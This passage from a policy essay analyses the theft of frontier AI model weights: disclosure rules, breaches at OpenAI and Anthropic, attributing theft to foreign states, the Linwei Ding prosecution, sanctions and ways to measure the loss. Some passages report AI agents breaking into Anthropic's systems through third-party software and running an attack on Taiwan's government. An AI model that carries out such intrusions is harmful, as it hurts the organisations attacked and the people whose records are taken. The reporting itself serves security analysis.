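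New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered the theft of weights if there was demonstrable evidence that the theft increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that lawmakers rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten act kept a 72-hour reporting deadline, but it probably doesn't cover a theft that injured nobody either. It does not take effect until January 2027.

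That leaves the EU with the clearest claim to be told about a theft, even though the models are American. The EU code is voluntary, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed it, and following it is the easiest way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce against developers of such models since August 2026. Under the code, a signatory that discovers a theft of weights must send the AI Office a first report within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. The AI Office must keep these reports confidential. The reporting duty may not cover models that a company uses only internally, because the AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, and an unreleased model may be the one that a foreign service wants most.

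### The rule that binds Anthropic

The securities rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, is the only one of the four that requires a public announcement. A listed company that suffers a cyber incident must decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. If it is, the company must file a public notice within four business days of making that decision, not of discovering the intrusion. The notice must describe the incident's nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, but the company does not have to say who was responsible.

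The rule has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November 2026. The company would find it hard to argue that the theft of its best model was immaterial. It told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). If the risk of theft justified a delay that might reduce revenue, investors would surely want to know about an actual theft. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could more easily argue that a theft was immaterial, because it earns most of its money from advertising and could lose a model without much effect on this year's profits. OpenAI was still privately held in early December, so the rule did not apply to it.

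The government can postpone the announcement. If the US attorney general tells the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company may wait up to 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary national-security cases a further 60. Any delay beyond 120 days needs an SEC order. In 2024 the Justice Department twice approved delays for AT&T after hackers took the call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. AT&T learned of the theft in April and disclosed it in July.

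If an intruder stayed hidden for the median 122 days and the government then delayed disclosure for the full 120 days, the public would learn of the theft about eight months after the break-in. By then the developer could have released a better model, and the news would be about the theft of an older one. The delay would also give the government time to prepare its response in private.

### What two labs did after a break-in

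OpenAI kept an early 2023 breach of its internal messaging system from the public for more than a year. The hacker took details of the company's technology from employees' discussions but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told staff at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and so saw no threat to national security. This account comes from *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report that appeared in The Star.

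The company's reliance on its own judgment of who the hacker was is a weakness. Intelligence services sometimes use freelancers, and the FBI could at least have checked for such a link. If the executives had been wrong, their mistake would also have kept the government from finding out.

The story came out about fifteen months after the staff meeting, through two people who spoke anonymously to reporters. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager at OpenAI, had written to the board after the breach that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him, for reasons the two sides dispute, and he alluded to the breach on a podcast. Telling the whole staff probably made a leak inevitable.

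OpenAI was much more open about an attack that failed. In October 2024 it announced that its security controls had blocked malware emailed to its employees by a suspected China-based group (Fortune, 2024). Companies benefit from publicizing attacks they have stopped, so the attacks that AI companies announce are a biased sample of the attacks they suffer.

An intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 became public mostly because the intruder wanted publicity. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems under the company's program for outside testers. The agents found a way in through third-party software for tasks such as sales and human resources in less than 12 hours. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models, but not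 the weights (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It also notified federal officials and found no sign that anyone else had used the same flaws, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the Washington Post's account. The report adds that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national-security implications and of not disclosing everything it did inside the company's systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to a minimum.

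The case is mildly encouraging about the first two steps, since Anthropic noticed something and told the government without any evident legal duty to do so. It is poor evidence about the third. Cathedral reportedly set out to highlight the weak security of American AI companies, and it gave a newspaper a draft of its findings, neither of which a spy would do. Anthropic also had a strong reason to be candid then, because it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the SEC on October 26, the day the story broke. A company that hides a known breach while selling shares risks serious lawsuits.

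### Venona, and why a government might keep quiet

Sometimes a government knows about espionage for decades before the public does. In February 1943, US Army codebreakers began working on encrypted Soviet telegrams, in a project later called Venona. The encryption should have been unbreakable because each page of random numbers was supposed to be used only once, but the Soviet manufacturer had duplicated some pages, which let the Americans recover parts of about 3,000 messages. In December 1946 one of the codebreakers, Meredith Gardner, read a 1944 telegram that listed scientists working on the atomic bomb. The decrypts later led investigators to the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs. The US government did not release the decrypts until 1995, fifteen years after the project ended.

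The secrecy prevented the prosecution of Theodore Hall, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory who had also given the Soviets secrets of the bomb. The FBI identified Hall from the decrypts in 1950 but would not reveal them in court, and it had no other evidence good enough for a trial. The public learned of his spying only in the 1990s.

For most of that time, the secrecy did little to hide the project from the Soviets. William Weisband, a linguist who worked alongside the codebreakers, told them about it in the 1940s, and Kim Philby, a Soviet agent in British intelligence, saw some of its results. The Soviets did not know exactly which messages the Americans could read, so there was still something to protect, but the American public knew no more about the project than the Soviets did.

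A weight theft could follow the same pattern if American intelligence discovered it by tapping a Chinese network or through an agent inside a Chinese company. Announcing the theft would prompt Beijing to look for the leak. Officials would be most tempted to keep quiet if the source was still producing intelligence, because it might also reveal where the stolen model was running and what its users were doing with it. They could warn the victim privately and ask it not to disclose how it had learned of the theft.

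Diplomacy is another reason to keep a theft secret, though in the distillation dispute the White House still made its accusation, which it may have softened because of the approaching Trump–Xi meeting. Embarrassment may be a stronger motive. After years of warnings about the labs' security, any administration that admitted to a theft would immediately be asked why it had not made the labs do more. It might also worry that the news would lower AI companies' share prices.

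The government also has strong reasons to announce a theft. It cannot indict or openly sanction the thief without making a public accusation, and it cannot easily ask Congress for new powers over the labs while hiding the best argument for them. Other labs would need a warning, which officials could give in secret, but each company they tell adds people who might talk. An administration that expects a leak has good reason to publish its own account first. It can confirm the theft without revealing how it found out.

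Secrecy was easier in the 1940s, when the secrets belonged to the government and nearly everyone who knew of the decrypts worked for it. A modern lab has thousands of employees, as well as outside investigators and cloud suppliers, and Anthropic also has shareholders with a right to sue. A theft that Anthropic discovered would therefore probably become public within a year. News of a theft at OpenAI might take longer to come out and depend on a leak, as it did after the company's 2023 breach. A theft known only to an intelligence agency is much less likely to become public, because the SEC's disclosure deadline does not start running until the company learns of the theft.

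## Proving that a foreign government was responsible

Once a theft is known, the victim's government has to decide whom to blame and convince others. How hard this is depends on the audience. Intelligence agencies can settle on a culprit using evidence they never publish, while prosecutors have to satisfy both a jury and a judge. In the first case to produce a conviction for economic espionage over AI technology, prosecutors convinced the jury in three hours but then failed to convince the judge.

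### Assessments, verdicts and public belief

American intelligence agencies usually state a judgment in two parts. The first is how likely something is, in standard terms where "likely" means a 55 to 80 percent chance and "almost certainly" means at least 95 percent. The second is their confidence in the judgment, which they rate as low, moderate or high depending on how good and how varied the evidence is. A judgment made with high confidence can still be wrong, and agencies that read the same reports can disagree. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, but the NSA had only moderate confidence.

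The September advisory on distillation said Beijing was "likely" aware of what the Chinese firms were doing. If the agencies used the word in its standard sense, they were allowing a 20 to 45 percent chance that Beijing did not know.

A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof. Prosecutors have to prove every element of the crime beyond reasonable doubt, including the defendant's intent, with evidence that the defense can see and challenge. An intercepted message might convince every analyst and still be useless at trial if the government won't reveal it, as with the Venona decrypts that identified Theodore Hall.

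Officials can also act on less evidence than a trial would require. An indictment needs only probable cause, and a sanction needs only a finding by the executive branch. The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon* (2025) blamed a Shanghai-based hacker for breaking into the Treasury's network, although no court had heard the evidence. Suing the foreign government is hardly possible. Feith's *The First "State Sponsor of Mass IP Theft"* explains that US law does not hold a foreign government liable for thefts that others commit on its behalf, and that China's government has sovereign immunity in American courts.

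Strong evidence does not guarantee that the public will accept a finding that a foreign government was responsible. After Russian hackers stole Democratic Party emails in 2016, US intelligence agencies blamed Russian military intelligence with high confidence, and in July 2018 the Justice Department indicted twelve of its officers. None of them has stood trial, but the case was about as strong as one can expect against a foreign intelligence service. Three days after the indictment, President Trump still cast doubt on the finding while appearing beside Putin in Helsinki.

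The shock argument depends most on whether the president and the leaders of Congress believe a foreign government was responsible, because they could order a reorganization. They would see the classified assessment and would not need to wait for a verdict. But they would need public support for anything expensive or intrusive, and most of the public would have to take the government's word.

### From China, by a company, for the state

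Investigators of a computer intrusion start with evidence such as the servers and accounts the attackers used, their malicious software and the way they moved through the network. Habits such as the hours the attackers work and the mistakes they repeat can also help identify them. Investigators then ask who would have wanted the stolen material. Sometimes an intelligence agency can add an informant's report or an intercepted conversation.

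Most of this evidence is weak on its own. Anyone can rent a server in Shanghai, and hackers copy and sell one another's tools. Motive narrows down the suspects less for a frontier model than for, say, a list of Chinese dissidents, because every capable intelligence service and many companies would want a frontier model. A case becomes strong when several kinds of evidence agree, since an impostor would have to fake all of them. The best evidence usually comes from inside the attacker's organization, and the accusing government is least willing to publish that evidence.

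Even good evidence may support a narrower claim than the one in the headlines. A trail of internet addresses can show that an attack came from China, or at least passed through it. To blame a Chinese company, investigators have to connect the attack to people who worked for it, or find the company using the stolen material. To blame the Chinese state, they need further evidence, such as orders, payments or a working relationship with a government office.

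In August 2026, the Justice Department seized internet domains behind a scanning platform and a traffic relay built by a group of contractors that the FBI calls QTFY. According to Lee, the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and the People's Liberation Army. The group had operated since 2018, and its intrusions reached Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. This client relationship is a much better link to the state than an address in China, but it doesn't show which client, if any, ordered a particular break-in, because a contractor might also steal something first and look for a buyer afterward.

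Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services when asked, so the state could probably obtain a model that a private company had stolen. That makes theft by companies more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the state asked for the theft.

### When AI agents do the hacking

Lee, who works on technology and Asian geopolitics at the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that Chinese AI is making attacks harder to trace, partly because the companies behind the Chinese models do not report criminal misuse. American labs can see how customers use their hosted models and sometimes report the hackers they find. Attackers can also run an open model on their own machines, so there may be no outside company with records to report.

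Lee's main example is an attack on Taiwan's government in early July 2026. A tool assembled from two open-source agent frameworks ran up to eight AI agents over four days. The agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli security firm that analyzed the attack, could not determine which AI model the attack used. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the intrusion but did not say who was behind it. Later that summer, the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and malware development.

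AI probably weakens evidence from attackers' habits more than other kinds of evidence. AI agents need not run during office hours, and they can write new code for each target instead of reusing tools analysts have seen before. Attacks by unrelated groups may also look alike if the groups use the same model.

Other evidence should be less affected. Dream could reconstruct much of the Taiwan attack even though it could not identify the model. Someone still has to rent the servers, choose the target and receive two terabytes of weights. An informant in a Chinese ministry is just as useful whether a person or an agent typed the commands. TeamT5 also evidently thought it could still recognize state-affiliated groups after they started using AI. So Lee is probably right that attribution will get harder, but the effect is likely to be larger for private security firms, which rely on technical traces,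 than for the NSA. That would be politically awkward, because outside experts would be less able to confirm the government's claims.

### What Linwei Ding took

The fullest test of attribution in an American court was the case of Linwei Ding, which involved no hacking. Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centers. For about a year from May 2022, he copied text from internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account.

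Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* gives more than 2,000 pages, probably because it counts only material containing the trade secrets in the charges. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents contained such secrets.

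The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, its networking cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They might have helped a company build a better data center, but they did not include the model weights it would need to run Gemini.

Ding's connections in China were mostly commercial. Around June 2022, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a startup called Rongshu, and he later spent five months in China, where he helped it raise money. In 2023 he founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and told investors that it could copy and adapt Google's system. That November he pitched it in Beijing at a demo day run by MiraclePlus, an investment firm and startup incubator (The Wire China, 2026).

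He also sought government support by applying to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai, one of the programs through which China recruits experts from abroad. He wrote that he wanted to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to international standards. The Justice Department also argued that he meant to help two government-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

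Google locked Ding out of its network after learning of his presentation. Prosecutors said that by then he had downloaded the files to his own computer, or was about to, and that he later lied to an investigator about having them.

### The charges and the verdict

A grand jury first indicted Ding for trade-secret theft in March 2024. In February 2025 prosecutors expanded the case to seven categories of secrets and charged him with one count of trade-secret theft and one count of economic espionage for each category. Each theft count carried a maximum penalty of 10 years in prison, and each espionage count carried a maximum of 15.

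Both crimes require the theft of a trade secret. Economic espionage also requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, or an agent or organization that the government controls. Judge Vince Chhabria explained in a 2025 ruling that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft and the thief need not have handed anything over, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He also explained that the benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic.

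On paper, the charge is easier to prove than its name suggests, because a thief who has never met a Chinese official could be guilty of it. Chhabria let the case go ahead mainly because Ding's company, according to an internal memo, was marketing its services to public universities and city governments. But he doubted the broader theory that Ding was guilty because Ding knew of China's AI ambitions and wanted to advance them. He thought Ding might just have wanted to profit from an opportunity the Chinese government was offering. At a hearing that April, Chhabria had said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

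At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not really secret, because more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, and that he had never used, sold or transferred them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury took three hours to convict him on all 14 counts.

An FBI official then announced that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The verdict did not go that far, because the jurors only had to find that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or something it controlled, not that he worked for it.

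### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Chhabria upheld the theft convictions in June. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven counts of economic espionage.

Much of the problem was timing. Prosecutors argued at trial that Ding stole the secrets when he uploaded them, between May 2022 and April 2023, but their best evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese government bodies came from the autumn of 2023. A thief must have criminal intent at the time of the theft, and Chhabria told prosecutors in June that it was a "real stretch" to infer Ding's intent in the spring from what he did months later.

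To get around this, the prosecutors argued that Ding had planned from the start to make his company succeed by partnering with the Chinese government, so his later conduct revealed an intent he already had. They also argued that his download of the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime, which would put part of the theft after the evidence of intent. Chhabria answered that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft. Ding's lawyer said that a few sentences at trial would have fixed the problem.

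Better timing might not have been enough, though. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria's view that by late 2023 Ding had only "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". There was no sign that his colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give any official the secrets. Selling a service to a government presumably benefits it, so one could argue that Chhabria read the law more narrowly in 2026 than he had in 2025. He seems to have wanted evidence that Ding intended to benefit the government or knew that he would, not just that he hoped to sell to it.

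Ding's incompetence helped him too. Chhabria called the evidence of his conduct "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) also points to timing and ineptitude as weaknesses in the proof of intent. A professional spy might leave less evidence of the theft, but any evidence investigators did find might show more planning.

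### Two appeals and a short sentence

On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution. The size of the fine is unclear because Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives it as $2,500, and Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

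Ding is appealing his theft convictions, and the Justice Department is appealing to restore the espionage convictions. The department has a better chance than the August ruling might suggest. The appeals court will decide for itself whether any rational jury could have convicted, reading the evidence in the prosecution's favor, and it can restore the jury's verdict without another trial.

Prosecutors can also cite *United States v. Zheng*, in which a federal appeals court in New York upheld an engineer's conviction for conspiring to commit economic espionage. Zheng had stolen turbine designs from his American employer, started two businesses in China, sought money from local governments there and explained how his plans fitted national policy. Much of this resembles Ding's case, but Zheng also sent the secrets to his business partner. The California court also does not have to follow the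 New York one, so the Justice Department could reasonably win or lose.

The courts have been slow. Ding began copying files in May 2022, and as of December 2026 they have still not settled whether he committed economic espionage. At that pace, a government that reorganized its security institutions within two years of a theft would have to act before the case was decided, and quite possibly before it had begun.

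### Sanctions without a state

On October 19, two months after the acquittal, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) lists all five.

The department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law that targets foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets. The theft must have contributed, or be reasonably likely to contribute, to a significant threat to the security, foreign policy or economy of the United States. The law also covers people and companies that gave significant support to the theft. For a foreign company, the president must choose at least five penalties from a list of twelve, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign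 Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions on one MiraclePlus fund block its property and prohibit all transactions with it except the import of goods, according to the entry reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

None of these conditions requires a foreign government to have been involved, so the executive branch could punish companies over Ding's theft even after a court had found too little evidence of a link to the Chinese state. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, because Chhabria also found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit Zhisuan, and the State Department accused Zhisuan of taking part in the theft or benefiting from it.

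Chhabria and the State Department differ more in how seriously they took the theft. Chhabria considered the scheme feeble and sentenced Ding to less than a year, while the State Department found the theft significant and consequential for national security. The department did not have to persuade a jury of this, and the companies had no trial at which to contest it. The dates also suited the department better, because the act covers thefts from January 5, 2023. That includes the last few months of Ding's uploads and the December download that prosecutors had failed to put to the jury as a crime.

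China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and threatened "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets. After a weight theft, Beijing could repeat that denial and quote an American judge in support.

Sanctions under this act therefore suggest that the government wants to respond to thieves it cannot reach, but they are weak evidence that it has proved a state's role. Even in such cases, it has used the act sparingly. It first did so in February 2026, more than three years after the act became law.

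### Other thefts, with and without a foreign state

The US first used the act after the case of Peter Williams, a former manager at the defense contractor L3Harris. Williams pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight components of hacking tools meant only for the US government and selected allies. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker, for $1.3 million, according to Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026). Operation Zero advertises that the Russian government is among its customers.

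Williams got 87 months in prison, more than seven times Ding's sentence. He pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft, not economic espionage, so prosecutors did not have to prove he knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Russian state. If someone stole model weights and sold them to a similar broker, prosecutors would face the same choice between a safe conviction for theft and a riskier attempt to prove espionage. They would often choose the theft charge, and the public record would then contain less about the foreign government's role.

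Anthony Levandowski took files about Google's self-driving cars as he left for Uber, in a case that involved no foreign state. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison after he pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts (Rosenblatt, 2020, *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*). President Trump later pardoned him. Ding got a shorter sentence than Levandowski for a theft that officials described as a threat to national security.

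An arrest at OpenAI shows how easily a foreign connection can be suggested before anyone has proved it. In late September 2026, staff found a recording device hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Its contents were encrypted. On October 9, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company. He has pleaded not guilty.

The Saudi national arrested on suspicion of planting a recording device at OpenAI is charged with intercepting conversations. Prosecutors can prove that charge without showing that a foreign government was involved or that a trade secret was stolen, and they do not appear to have publicly accused Saudi Arabia of anything. Many readers would still reasonably conclude that a state was behind it, because the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording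 Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives his nationality in the headline and quotes the director of national intelligence on protecting American technology from "foreign threats". That conclusion may turn out to be right, but it is only a guess so far.

| Defendant | Target | Offense | Sentence | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding | Google's AI supercomputing documents | Trade-secret theft; espionage counts under appeal | A year less a day | Alleged, but the judge found the evidence insufficient |
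| Williams | Hacking tools from L3Harris | Trade-secret theft | 87 months | The buyer sold to the Russian government, among others |
| Levandowski | Google's self-driving car files | Trade-secret theft | 18 months | None |
| Alfozan | Executives' conversations at OpenAI | Interception (charged) | Awaiting trial | No public accusation |

Taiwan and South Korea have made prosecutions of this kind easier with laws that don't require proof that a foreign government was responsible. Taiwan's National Security Act covers the theft of certain core technologies for use abroad, whoever uses them. In August 2025 prosecutors charged three former employees of the chipmaker TSMC under the act with stealing secrets of the company's most advanced manufacturing process. The alleged beneficiary was Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment maker, rather than a hostile government. South Korean law also has special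 penalties for taking core technology out of the country, and in December 2025 prosecutors there charged ten people over the leak of Samsung's memory-chip technology to the Chinese company CXMT.

A similar American law would have fitted Ding's case well, since he planned to use Google's technology in China and told investors so. It would let prosecutors treat a weight theft as a national-security crime without proving anything about Beijing's role, so a conviction would not be evidence that Beijing was responsible.

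### What each kind of weight theft could prove

If hackers working from abroad took the weights, the U.S. government would probably reach an assessment of who was responsible within months, but it might never bring anyone to trial. Its confidence would depend on whether the attackers used known servers and tools and whether American intelligence had a source inside the responsible organization. It could indict named officers or contractors, as it did with the Russians in 2018, and sanction their companies. That would be enough for an administration that already wanted to act. The White House did not wait for a trial before accusing Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable. An administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could point to gaps in the evidence, and there would be more of them if AI ran the attack.

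Prosecutors have the best chance of proving a foreign government's responsibility in court if it recruited an insider, because that person may still be in the United States, where the FBI can make an arrest. They would look for payments, messages from a handler, and instructions about which files to take. American juries do convict on such evidence. In 2021 a jury in Ohio found Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, guilty of conspiring to commit economic espionage against aviation companies. The FBI caught him by having one of his targets, a GE Aviation engineer, arrange to meet him in Belgium.

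The case against an insider who had no handler would look much like Ding's. An engineer might copy a model first and approach Chinese companies or officials later. Copying weights can take less than an hour, so there may be very little evidence of what the engineer intended at the time. Prosecutors have presumably learned to charge each later copy and transfer as a separate theft, which would help if the engineer had found a government buyer by then, but not if the buyer was a private company.

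When a company is the thief, the theft may be the easiest part to prove, provided that investigators can obtain its model and compare the weights. The company's ownership then matters because American economic espionage law treats an organization that a foreign government substantially owns or controls as an arm of that government. A theft meant to benefit a state-owned laboratory could therefore qualify as economic espionage without proof that Beijing ordered it. Prosecutors would still have to prove the theft. They charged the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua in 2018, but a judge later acquitted it of both economic espionage and conspiring to steal trade secrets, the Daily Journal reported. Because the state owned the company, the case probably didn't fail for lack of a link to the government.

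The leading Chinese AI developers are mostly private companies, so it would be hard to link a theft by one of them to the state. Investigators might show beyond serious doubt that a company was running a stolen American model and still have no evidence that any official had known about it. The US government could indict the company, sanction it and cut off its supply of chips. If it told the public, truthfully, that a Chinese company had stolen the model, many people would conclude that the Chinese government was responsible.

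## Measuring what was lost

The victim of a theft still has its model, so identifying the thief does not show that the theft did much damage. Judging whether the loss is serious requires a way to measure it, and the available measures can give very different results for the same theft.

### Four measures of loss

| Measure | What it counts | Who would accept it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
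| Replacement cost | What it would cost to build the model again | Prosecutors, journalists | The victim still has the model |
| Lost revenue | Sales the victim loses because of the theft | Investors, civil courts | An intelligence service takes no customers |
| Lost lead | Months of advantage over the thief | AI companies, officials who work on competition with China | Nobody outside can see the thief's research |
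| New means of harm | What the thief can now do to others and could not do before | Intelligence agencies, the military | Most of the evidence is secret |

Replacement cost is the easiest to calculate. Epoch AI estimates that xAI spent $490 million training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Using Epoch's data through July 2026, Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's. Epoch AI had earlier projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

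The figure could be much higher if it included the work that came before the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and models that never came out. Final runs made up 12 percent of the spending at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax. A prosecutor who counted all this spending could therefore report a cost four to ten times higher for the same files. Counting the experiments is defensible because the company needed them to work out how to train the model, but many will also help with the next one. The thief probably saved less than the victim spent, because a company that follows the leaders can skip many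 of their failed experiments.

Lost revenue could exceed the training cost fairly quickly if the thief sold access to the model. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Losing 1 percent of that would cost $168 million a quarter, and nine months of such losses would exceed what xAI spent on training Grok 4. But it would be hard to tell which customers had left because of the theft. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes a fear among investors that cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, will ruin the frontier labs' margins even without a theft. If a spy agency kept the stolen model to itself, the victim might lose no sales.

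Politicians would probably cite a larger figure. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites an FBI estimate that Chinese intellectual property theft and corporate espionage cost American companies nearly $600 billion a year. The estimate covers every industry and can't be used to price a single model.

The other two measures, time saved and new means of harm, are closer to what worries national security officials. Historians judge the atomic spies mostly by how much time they saved the Soviet bomb project, usually estimated at a year or two, and not by what the Manhattan Project cost. New means of harm, such as cyberattacks the thief could not have carried out with its own models, are the most alarming loss and the hardest to measure.

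### How big the American lead is

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and proprietary models by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when released.

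Other estimates are similar or somewhat larger. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by four months on average since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide to real ability, because developers cannot train on questions they haven't seen. However, this comparison is older than Raschka's.

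The gap also looks wider in hacking, where it matters most for national security. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking gap at six to seven months in October, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Britain's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Open-weight models are a reasonable stand-in for Chinese models because Chinese companies make most of the best ones. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on December 3. But all these comparisons use publicly available models. Raschka notes that the labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and the true American lead could be longer by however long the labs hold back their best models. Chinese companies may have private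 models too.

### An illustration of the months gained

The time a thief gains is not the same as the victim's lead. As an illustration, suppose the victim leads by L months, both sides progress at the same rate, and the thief can run the stolen model at once. On day one, the thief's best model improves by L months. But the stolen model's advantage then shrinks by a month every month, and it disappears after L months, when the thief's own models catch up.

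Using the stolen model might also speed up the thief's own research. If research goes faster by a fraction s, the thief's own models catch up with the stolen one after L/(1+s) months instead of L. The thief keeps this gain of sL/(1+s) months even after the stolen model is obsolete. With L = 6 and s = 0.25, the thief catches up after 4.8 months, a gain of 1.2 months. If both sides then progress at the same rate, the victim's lead stays at 4.8 months instead of 6.

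The lasting gain, in months, varies with the lead and the speed-up as follows.

| Victim's lead | s = 0.1 | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 12 months | 1.1 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |

Doubling the lead, L, doubles the lasting gain, while doubling the speed-up increases it by less. Even an enormous speed-up cannot produce a lasting gain larger than L, because the stolen model stops helping once the thief has an equally good model of its own.

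One way a shortage of chips can reduce the gain is by delaying the thief. If the thief needs two months to assemble enough chips, its own models make two months of progress in the meantime. With L = 6 and s = 0.25, the theft is then worth four months at first and 0.8 months in the long run.

A chip shortage also forces the thief to divide its chips between running the stolen model and running its own experiments. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If the stolen model doubles the amount of work the thief's researchers get done and takes none of their chips, their progress speeds up by 46 percent. If running the model takes 30 percent of their research chips, the speed-up falls to about 25 percent. If it takes more than roughly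 57 percent, they make slower progress than before the theft. Even these figures overstate the speed-up in overall AI progress, because AI also improves through larger training runs, which need more chips as well as better ideas.

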